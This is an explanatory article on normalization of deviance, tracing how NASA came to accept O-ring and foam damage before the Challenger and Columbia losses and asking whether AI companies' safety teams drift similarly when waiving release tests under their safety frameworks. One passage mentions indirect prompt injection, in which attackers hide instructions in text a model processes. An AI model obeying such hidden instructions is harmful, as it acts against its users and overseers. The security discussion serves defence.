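# Normalization of deviance in AI safety teams

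## What normalization of deviance means and what AI safety teams do

Normalization of deviance is the process by which people in an organisation come to accept repeated, apparently harmless departures from a standard as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in her study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986. Safety researchers have since used it in aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and other risky industries, and some writers have recently applied it to artificial intelligence. It is hard to tell whether the process occurs among the people who test and approve the most capable AI models, because most of their decisions never become public.

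The process usually starts with a reasonable exception. Someone sets a rule aside for a stated reason, and nothing bad happens. The next person who faces the same choice sees what colleagues did and does the same, with less argument. After enough rounds, the exception becomes normal practice, and a new employee may never learn that there was a rule. The baseline against which people compare a new decision has shifted from the written rule to the last decision.

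Norm drift is a broader term for any cumulative movement of a working standard away from its original level, whatever the cause. Normalization of deviance is one possible cause, and much of the difficulty with the AI evidence is in telling which cause is at work.

### How an AI company decides to release a model

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that train the most capable models employ safety teams, which test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, design safeguards and advise on release. The company's safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards, largely determines what they test for. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks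 began as voluntary promises, but California law now requires large developers to publish one and follow it.

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. OpenAI has committed not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The Critical level covers threats with no ready precedent and requires safeguards while the model is still in development. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on Californian and European rules in May 2026 but kept this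 framework as the foundation of its approach.

Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that signals the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can judge the model to be above or below the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", a slower check such as expert testing or a laboratory study. For a model above the threshold, staff write a further report on the planned safeguards and the remaining risk, and the group then recommends for or against release.

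The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Similarly, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft the risk assessment, but the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and what it means for development and release. Anthropic's board and its separate oversight trust are told of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Google DeepMind's framework (2025), which is built around "critical capability levels", also describes explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable.

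A safety team can slow a release by asking for more tests or by declining to endorse the safeguards, and company leaders decide whether the objection holds. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the team or the leaders took a given step. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing Astra, a model in development. After considering several days of results and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity, as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then slowed the model but did not disclose who made that decision, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

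Following the Financial Times, TNW reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Nobody disputes that different senior people now lead the work on these subjects. TNW's concern is that no single team sees all the risks, but its article also gives the opposite case, that colleagues can end up filing warnings with a central team and forgetting them, and that specialists who sit close to the engineers may catch more. The arrangement matters for normalization of deviance mainly if it leaves nobody who remembers why the company made an exception.

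The public gets a system card, also called a model card, which is the company's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each area and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks necessary. Anthropic also publishes system cards, and every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that covers its deployed models together. It promises to discuss in that report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from its earlier descriptions.

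Safety teams do all this on a short cycle. A figure in OpenAI's framework implies that a full generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, took around twenty weeks in 2024. By April 2025 the company could release better models "more often than ever", and it gave this as a reason to rely on automated tests that can keep up, with occasional deep dives to check them. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a separate schedule rather than with each release.

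When time is short, it also makes sense to reuse old work, and the rules allow it. OpenAI's framework applies to a new release only if the model could plausibly reach a threshold that an existing safeguards report does not address. If the company fine-tunes (trains a little further) a model below the High threshold, the new version will ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. A tester who relies on work from the previous release may therefore be following the policy.

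### How a test drops off the checklist

A fictional example shows how this can go wrong. A company's release checklist requires an expert exercise before every launch, in which outside biologists spend ten working days finding out how much laboratory help they can get from the model. The checklist also includes an automated biology test with a warning level of 60. In January a model scores 40 on the test, goes through the full exercise and does well.

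In March the company wants to release a small update, but the biologists are busy until April. The head of testing writes a waiver, a recorded decision to proceed with a requirement unmet, pointing out that the new model is a fine-tuned version of the January one and that its automated score has moved by only one point, to 41. The head of safety signs it. The decision is defensible, and the launch goes ahead without trouble.

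In June, a newly trained model scores 52. The launch is nine days away, and the exercise takes ten. On the waiver form, the head of testing gives the reason as "same as March". Neither of the reasons from March still holds, because this model is not a version of the one the biologists examined and the score has risen by 11 points. But 52 is below 60, and the form looks like the last one. The reviewer asks whether anything went wrong after the March release, learns that nothing did, and signs.

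In September a new project manager tidies the checklist and deletes the line for the expert exercise because it has not run since January. The testers who notice the edit agree that the line was out of date. The September model scores 58, and the company releases it without a waiver because the checklist no longer requires the exercise. The system card accurately lists every test the company ran, but readers cannot tell from the list that one was dropped.

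Each launch looks like a small change from the previous one, but since the January rule, the company has released a model that scores 18 points higher on a test of dangerous knowledge, without the check it once thought every launch needed. The important step probably came in June. The March waiver was based on two facts about one particular model, and in June the head of testing repeated its conclusion without those facts to support it. By September the deletion was housekeeping, and nobody involved had to believe they were taking a risk.

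### What the term does not cover

This would have been a knowing violation if the head of testing had known in June that the March reasons no longer applied, had thought the exercise necessary, and had skipped it anyway to protect the launch date. Scholars of organisations call someone who weighs the gains from breaking a safety rule against the costs an "amoral calculator". Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, contrast this figure with the people in Vaughan's account, who were competent and sincerely believed that the Challenger launch was safe. The threat of punishment may deter someone who knows they are breaking a rule, but it does little about someone who thinks they are following one. Real cases can fall in between, since people under a deadline may be only partly aware that they are breaking a rule.

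Or suppose the company had announced in August that it was replacing the expert exercise with the automated test, and had published evidence that the two give the same answer. That would be an openly argued change of standard, which outsiders could dispute. Anthropic made a change of this kind in its own policy. Earlier versions committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The third version, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Even if that argument is poor or convenient, Anthropic put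 it in writing beside the commitment it replaced, and the policy requires board approval and a public change log for such revisions. If the standard ends up lower, the change counts as norm drift rather than normalization of deviance, because it didn't depend on anyone mistaking the new standard for the old one.

A single error is easier to distinguish from normalization of deviance. A tester who runs a test on the wrong version of a model, discovers the mistake and reruns the test has not accepted the error. Normalization begins if wrong versions keep turning up and the team stops rerunning the tests.

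Normalization of deviance is hard to identify in AI when nobody has set a standard to deviate from. Older industries built up their rules over decades, often after accidents. AI companies have had little time to do so, and Barkett and colleagues observe that without a mature standard, whatever the industry currently does becomes the baseline. Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, nine set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. The framework from Cohere, a developer of language models, has neither. A company that continues to train a worrying model, with no rule about when to stop, may be behaving recklessly, but it has not departed from a standard of its own. A critic who calls its conduct deviant has to name another standard, such as a law or the practice of its peers. OpenAI filled one such gap with a default. In April 2025 it had not yet specified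 what safeguards would be good enough for a model at the Critical level, so its framework calls for a halt to further development until it has.

### How the term reached AI

Programmers had borrowed the phrase before anyone applied it to AI models. Dan Luu's essay *Normalization of deviance* collects practices at technology companies that seemed ordinary to insiders but alarmed outsiders. One of its examples is a pleasant employer that lost perhaps half its new hires within a year. This uses the term loosely, since high turnover does not obviously breach any standard.

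The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the concept of normalization of deviance to AI in a December 2025 essay. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) brought its main argument to a wide readership by quoting it in a blog post of the same title, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger writes about trust in the output of language models. Models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker has hidden instructions in the text they process, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. Software vendors nevertheless let that output trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time this goes well, so vendors and their customers relax, and some drop human checks altogether. They confuse, in Rehberger's words, "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

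The mechanism here is recognisably Vaughan's, with each success making the next step easier. But in Rehberger's account, product teams and the organisations that buy from them are the ones who lower their guard, and they depart from ordinary security practice, which has little to do with safety frameworks or release decisions. Willison also describes deviance as "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards". Ignoring a protocol is closer to a knowing violation, since people can hardly do it unawares.

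Later writers applied the term to the AI companies themselves. Of the uses described here, only the one by Barkett and colleagues concerns safety staff, and its evidence is indirect. They argue from public departures, revised policies and past industrial disasters, without records of what any team of testers skipped or waived. They accept that the same evidence could come from organisations that are learning.

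## How NASA came to accept O-ring damage

The Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* contains memos, review charts and testimony from NASA and its booster contractor, some of it going back to the award of the contract in 1973. Readers can use these records to trace how the standard changed from no O-ring damage to tolerable damage, and who accepted each step. Writers on AI don't have public records like these, so they have to guess what safety teams waived.

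### The joint and its two rings

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a Utah company, built their motors in steel segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, and crews stacked the segments at the launch site in Florida. At each connection between stacked segments, called a field joint, the rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the other. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, circled the booster inside the joint to close the gap, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. The designers intended the pressure at ignition to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it, with the secondary ring behind it as a backup. The joint at the nozzle had its own pair of O-rings.

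Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings. That was the original baseline, and any scorching departed from it.

Doubts about the joint design arose in 1977, four years before the first flight, when Thiokol filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. The case held, but the two sides of the joint bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches when they should have pressed together. This reduced the compression on the O-rings just when they had to seal. Thiokol's engineers did not think this "joint rotation" would cause significant problems and scheduled no more tests of it. Marshall's engineers disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In January 1979 he drafted a second memo, which his branch chief signed. It warned that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal completely, and the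 Commission found no reply to it.

This early episode is hard to describe as drift, because nobody had become used to a problem yet. Two groups of engineers interpreted the same test results differently, and the group that wanted a redesign never got an answer.

In November 1980 NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. More tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about this, and in December they changed the rating to Criticality 1, which meant the joint had no backup. The joint now broke a programme rule that such systems must survive a single failure. Michael Weeks of NASA headquarters signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Two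 officials told the Commission that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, which Weeks denied.

The new rating seems to have changed few minds. Several managers testified that they still expected the secondary ring to work unless the parts fit together unusually badly, and documents at Marshall and Thiokol carried the old 1R label for years.

### Seven flights

The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with a primary O-ring eroded by 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion ever found in a primary ring from a recovered field joint. Nobody raised the damage at the readiness reviews for the third flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system, so this first departure from the baseline passed without any decision to accept it.

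The table lists the flights that mattered most. NASA numbered its early missions in order and later switched to codes such as 41-B. Challenger's last flight was 51-L.

| Flight | Launch | Joint temperature | Damage to the rings | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | November 1981 | 70°F | 0.053 inches of erosion in a field joint | No discussion at the next flight's reviews |
| 41-B | February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | NASA accepted the possibility of erosion |
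| 51-C | January 1985 | 53°F | Hot gas passed the primary ring in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring | NASA accepted the risk, citing the earlier decision |
| 51-B | April 1985 | 75°F | A nozzle joint's primary ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; its secondary ring lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it flight by flight |
| 61-A | October 1985 | 75°F | Soot passed the primary ring in two field joints | No mention at the next flight's top review |
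| 61-C | January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Challenger launched 16 days later |
| 51-L | 28 January 1986 | 31°F | A field joint in the right booster failed | Loss of the shuttle and its crew of seven |

Part of the damage came from a safety check. After assembly, technicians blew air between the two rings to make sure they held. At low pressure the putty could hold the air back and hide a faulty ring, so by flight 41-B Marshall and Thiokol had raised the test pressure in the field joints from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure left holes in the putty, and at ignition those holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. Field joints had shown damage on one of the first nine flights. From 41-B onwards they showed damage or heating on six of fifteen, according to the Commission's table, although its text gives the share as over half. Engineers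 at both organisations knew about this side effect but kept the higher pressure because they thought an untested ring was worse. That was a defensible choice, but it made scorched rings common.

### How one review became the standard for the next

In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan found that the same five steps recurred in the history of the joint. A signal of danger appeared, officials acknowledged that the risk might have grown, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle launched. If it returned safely, the flight became part of the evidence for the next review.

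NASA's reviews went up through four levels, from the contractor (Level IV) to the project managers at Marshall (Level III), the shuttle programme office in Houston (Level II) and headquarters (Level I). After 41-B, Thiokol filed a problem report and Marshall opened a tracking record. Thiokol's engineers then calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held a pressure of 3,000 pounds per square inch, which left a margin of about five per cent. On 30 March 1984 the Level I review accepted the possibility of some erosion, and 41-C flew a week later. NASA's deputy administrator ordered a formal review of the seals, but the final response took until August 1985. By then the working limit had gone from zero to 0.090 inches.

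The cycle repeated after 51-C, the coldest launch so far. Gas had blown past the primary ring in two joints and blackened the grease behind it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, urgently requested a history of every such incident and the reasons for accepting them. Thiokol's analysis, which ran to 18 pages in Mulloy's briefing at Marshall, listed low temperature as a factor for the first time. The company concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". By the Level I review of 21 February 1985, the 18 pages had shrunk to a single chart with no mention of temperature. The chart described the risk as acceptable because of limited exposure and redundancy, and cited the 41-C review.

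Both reasons were weak. The 0.090-inch limit applied to a ring that had already sealed, as Mulloy later explained to the Commission. On 51-C, gas got past rings before they sealed, which erodes a ring much faster. NASA had also officially stopped counting on the secondary ring for redundancy in 1982. The fictional head of testing who wrote "same as March" made the same kind of mistake.

The damage on 51-B should have been harder to accept, because the primary ring in a nozzle joint had eroded nearly twice as far as the supposed maximum. In July 1985 Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, which by Marshall's definition blocks a launch until engineers have fixed the problem or someone gives sufficient reason to think it will not occur on the next flight. Thiokol and Marshall decided that the old leak check, at 100 pounds per square inch, had missed a faulty ring in that joint, and they raised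 the pressure to 200. On that basis Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He testified that he had waived it for Challenger too, but the Commission found no record of that.

The constraint covered only the nozzle joint, and the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that engineers had used the same kind of analysis for both, so they should have doubted it for the field joints once it failed for the nozzle joint. Mulloy answered that the field joints already had the stronger leak check.

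In December 1985, at Marshall's request, Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring entries in the tracking system. Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the proposal, was still working on a fix. When the chairman asked why he would close a problem he had not solved, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the entries closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy called this a clerical error. The system therefore flagged nothing at Challenger's readiness review, and senior officials in Houston and Washington did not know that a constraint existed. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, in which an organisation's layers keep information from decision-makers even though nobody is hiding it.

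### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site could fall to about 18°F overnight. At 8:45 that evening they joined a conference call with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, argued that cold rubber would move into the gap too slowly. In a bench test the previous June, a ring at 75°F had lost contact with a moving metal plate for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended delaying the launch until the rings reached at least 53°F.

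That figure was the temperature of the rings on 51-C, the coldest launch before Challenger, which had come back with the blackened grease. So even the people who wanted to stop the launch set their limit at the worst case NASA had already accepted. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, argued from a fixed limit instead. He understood that the motor had to work between 40 and 90°F, and he could not see how NASA could accept a launch below 40. Mulloy replied that the 40-degree limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was well above 40.

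Mulloy also objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. He cited two laboratory tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted about thirty minutes.

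According to testimony in the Rogers Commission's report, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Boisjoly testified that nobody polled the engineers. Thiokol then returned to the call and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Reinartz also chose not to tell the programme office in Houston about the argument over the O-rings. When he and Mulloy phoned its manager half an hour later, Mulloy discussed the ships that recovered the boosters but did not mention the argument.

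Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the burden of proof was reversed that night. At an ordinary readiness review, the contractor had to show that its hardware was fit to fly. This time, Lund said, his team had tried to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. No engineer could have proved that with the data they had. Boisjoly had said on the call that he could not quantify his concern, and someone had pointed out that soot had also got past the O-rings on flight 61-A, at 75°F.

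The participants compared temperatures only among flights with damage, which ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. This comparison, now a standard lesson in statistics, works only for the field joints. If the nozzle joints are included, the Commission's table shows damage or heating on ten of the twenty warm flights, and the boosters from another of the twenty sank before anyone could inspect them. Damage to the field joints, the type that failed, was linked to cold, but the link is weaker in the full record than most retellings suggest.

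### Followers of rules or takers of risks

The Commission largely blamed the managers. It found that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared accepting this risk to playing Russian roulette. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission's verdict was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous.

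Vaughan disagrees, arguing in *System Effects*, a later chapter on both shuttle accidents, that each decision made sense to the people making it and that following the rules reassured them. Every mission had faults in many parts, so a fault alone did not cause alarm. Some signals of danger were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one without. Others looked weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. Thiokol, for instance, partly attributed the damage on flight 51-C to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the signals became routine. Eight of the nine shuttle flights in 1985 came back with some damage or heating in a field or nozzle joint.

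Her strongest evidence is that NASA always halted flights to repair faults that were a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. Managers who were knowingly risking lives to keep to the schedule would have had little reason to stop for the duct but not for the O-rings. Boisjoly's testimony also supports her account. He said that his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions had been the secondary ring's ability to seal in the first moments after ignition. He was the fiercest opponent of the launch, but he had accepted damage within past experience until the evidence from 1985 changed his mind.

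But staff did not always follow the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme office in Houston, and Marshall did not. Officials also handled the 1983 waiver outside the board that normally processed such requests, although the board's representatives signed it. Mulloy maintained that the teleconference concerned a Level III matter that broke no launch rule and needed no waiver. The programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, testified that critical problems had to be reported to him and to headquarters. Whether Mulloy broke a rule depended on whether he thought the problem was critical, and years of accepting O-ring damage had led him to think it was not.

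Boisjoly's evidence remains the best challenge to Vaughan's account, though he gave it ten years before her book appeared. On 31 July 1985 he wrote to Lund that the company had "mistakenly accepted" flying without fear of failure, and that if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had, the result could be loss of life. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling began a report on the seal team's lack of support with the word "HELP!" Ebeling later told other members of the team that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the joint. The managers who received these warnings almost certainly knew that some of their own engineers feared a disaster, though they may still have thought the engineers were wrong.

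Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex technologies, objected in the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan attributed to culture what she should have attributed to power. In his view, the launch showed managers using their authority to overrule engineers. The private discussion at Thiokol fits this description closely, since everyone in the room had heard the objections and the people with the authority to decide set them aside. Vaughan pays more attention to power in a later chapter, where she criticises the Commission for leaving out managers' power over engineers, which stifled the engineers' contribution to crucial decisions.

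The two explanations probably cover different parts of the history. Power explains how four managers could reverse a recommendation in half an hour, and perhaps why Ray's memos went unanswered. It explains less about 1984 and early 1985, when Thiokol's own engineers supplied the calculations that made erosion acceptable. Normalization also helps explain why the managers could use their power so easily that night, since seven flights had already returned with damaged or heated field joints.

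The people who normalised the O-ring damage were mostly engineers and managers responsible for the booster. Vaughan notes that NASA's internal safety staff depended on the wider agency for money, authority and information, and heard about a problem only if project engineers had defined it as serious. Challenger therefore shows more directly how project staff can lower a standard without the safety team hearing about it, and is weak evidence about how a safety team comes to lower its own standards.

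### Foam

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after a similar history. The shuttle's original requirements prohibited its large external fuel tank from shedding debris on the way up, apart from normal wear caused by heating. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), Columbia returned from its first flight, in 1981, needing more than 300 new heat-shield tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known how much debris would strike it.

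The largest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a hand-carved wedge near a strut that joined the tank to the shuttle. In the first known loss, in June 1983, a piece measuring 19 by 12 inches came off. NASA logged it as an anomaly that had to be resolved before the next launch, then closed the entry because crews had repaired the tiles, although nobody had corrected the shedding. In 1992, after a 26-inch piece came off, one NASA office classified the damage as an accepted risk and another decided that it was not a safety issue.

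In October 2002, a piece of foam from the same ramp gouged a booster on flight STS-112. Analysts recommended logging another anomaly, but for the first time after a known loss from this ramp, managers declined and instead assigned the tank's engineers to study the cause. The study's deadline slipped past the next two launches. At the readiness review on 31 October, the tank's project manager argued that foam had not yet caused serious damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office estimated a 99 per cent chance that no foam would come off the same area. The Board found that this estimate left out earlier losses and ignored flights without usable pictures. After correcting for both, it put the rate of loss at about one flight in ten.

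On 16 January 2003, foam from the left ramp struck Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch. Managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The shuttle broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew. NASA later set up an engineering authority separate from the programme's budget and schedule.

NASA came to accept foam loss much as it had accepted O-ring damage, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like those Boisjoly and Ebeling wrote about the O-rings. Normalization may have gone further with foam, since even the engineers closest to it left no record of alarm before Columbia's last flight. The Board also rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, because a player knows that the next shot may kill. This argument is not independent support for Vaughan, since she largely wrote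 the chapter that makes it, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The documents on foam still support her, because engineers and managers produced them before any investigation.

### The cases that never reach an inquiry

Researchers have since looked for the same process in other dangerous work. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) searched four databases and found 33 papers on high-risk industries that met its criteria. It identified four themes: people grew used to risk, they faced production pressure, workplace culture supported the new habit, and nothing bad happened to correct it. Sedlar and colleagues offer this as a preliminary framework and recommend testing it on first-hand data. The same explanation recurs across industries, which suggests that NASA was not unusual, but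 this may also be because authors who knew the Challenger story looked for similar ones.

A more serious difficulty is that the cases studied are those that ended in accidents. Investigators work backwards from an accident, and in almost any large organisation they examined this closely, they would find some rule that people had gradually stopped following. NASA accepted faults in many other parts of the shuttle, but the harmless ones have received less attention. Someone who studies only disasters cannot tell how often relaxed standards lead to them. Managers made the same mistake on a smaller scale when they compared temperatures only among flights with O-ring damage.

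Seven shuttle flights landed safely with damaged or heated O-rings in their field joints, and six of the seven known losses of foam from the left ramp did no serious harm. These counts give a rough idea of how often a single step in a dangerous drift has no serious consequences, and they show that most steps can look harmless. They cannot give a general rate, because the cold and the size of the foam varied so much and NASA's cameras missed many flights.

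The selection problem does not undermine the claim that normalization took place. If NASA had waited for a warm day in February 1986 and Challenger had returned safely, the charts from 1984 and 1985 would still contain the same reasoning. In them, NASA used a limit of 0.090 inches that had not existed before, and referred to 41-C when it needed a new argument. A reader could have identified the process from those charts without knowing how it ended. The warnings were not invented in hindsight either, since Ray wrote his years before the accident and Boisjoly wrote his months before.

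The disasters cannot show how dangerous such a process usually is. To measure this, researchers would have to choose a set of waivers before anyone knew the results and follow all of them. They would then compare the waivers that staff justified by citing the previous waiver with the ones staff justified anew from the original requirement.

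## Why past success is taken as proof of safety

Before Challenger's last launch, the space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. That record was evidence of safety, because if the shuttle had failed on one flight in three, NASA would almost certainly have lost one by then. But NASA's managers needed to know whether the shuttle was very safe or fairly dangerous, and they could not tell from the record.

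### What 24 successful flights could prove

If every flight carries the same unknown risk of disaster, p, and no flight affects the next, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − p)^24. The usual 95 per cent upper limit for p is the risk at which a run this good would have a 1-in-20 chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^24 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7 per cent. By that standard, 24 successful flights cannot rule out a one-in-nine chance of killing the crew on each flight.

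That limit is close to a worst case, and a best estimate would be lower. One way to estimate the risk is to treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first flight, then update on the results. After n successes and no failures, the expected risk on the next flight is 1/(n + 2), which here is 1/26, or about 3.8 per cent. The starting assumption is too pessimistic for a spacecraft, since it implies an even chance of losing the first one. Someone with good engineering reasons to expect a low risk can defend a much smaller number, but the support for it comes almost entirely from those reasons, because 24 successful flights add little evidence.

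In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. If management had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Feynman also collected estimates for the main engines alone. The last column of the table shows how likely 24 flights without an engine disaster would be if each estimate were correct.

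| Who made the estimate | Risk of engine failure per mission | Chance of 24 clean flights |
|---|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 79% or 62% |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 | 92% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

The flight record is compatible with every estimate in the table. Someone who initially thought failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 were equally likely should, after 24 successes, have shifted only to 44 per cent for the first and 56 per cent for the second. To establish management's figure from flights alone, at 95 per cent confidence, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. The table also doesn't show a simple split between cautious engineers and confident managers, because the manufacturer's engineers were far more optimistic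 than Marshall's.

Better evidence was available from earlier solid-fuel rockets. A range safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 flights, of which 121 failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman allowed a failure rate of 1 in 50 for mature designs and thought great care might bring it below 1 in 100, though the shuttle carried two boosters and so ran the risk twice. NASA officials replied that those rockets had no crew, and that a crewed vehicle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that they cited past successes as support but refused to estimate reliability from past failures. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, about 1 in 68, close to what the working engineers had estimated.

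A clean record also depends on what people agree to call a failure. In American civil aviation, a cracked turbine blade counted as one. After engineers found cracks in many blades of a fuel pump in the shuttle's main engine, the programme came to count only a complete break, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that the argument for the change might be correct, since cracks may grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them between flights. But the main evidence for it was that three engines had run for a long time with a few cracked blades without losing a blade.

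Feynman found one part of the shuttle programme where standards had not slipped. An independent group tested the flight software as a suspicious customer would, and these late checks had found unexpected errors only about six times in the programme's history. Managers had recently suggested cutting the tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history. Feynman objected that even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. The managers were treating the good record as a reason to drop tests that had probably helped produce it.

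### How people judge a lucky escape

Anyone who counts only disasters ignores most of the evidence. Feynman pointed out that if the true risk is not tiny, a reasonable number of flights will produce troubles and near failures that give warning of it. The scorched O-rings were such a warning. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, should therefore worry people more than a flight on which everything worked.

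In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, and also NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and gave clearly lower ratings only when the mission had failed. In a later experiment, all the participants saw the same data on failures, and some also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Those who read it felt safer and tended to choose the riskier option.

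Some of this could be sound reasoning, since surviving a hazard is weak evidence that it is survivable and justifies lowering the estimated risk a little. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They suggest, more speculatively, that the feeling of risk comes from association and the probability estimate from applying rules. If they are right, a release form on which testers enter a probability could miss the change, because the number might stay the same while the testers became more willing to go ahead.

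Later experiments studied how people respond to hurricanes. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argued in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that learning of an earlier near miss can make people underestimate their risk. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, participants who had had a near miss were less willing to evacuate and chose less insurance than others did, in some cases none. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters behaved the same way as the general public.

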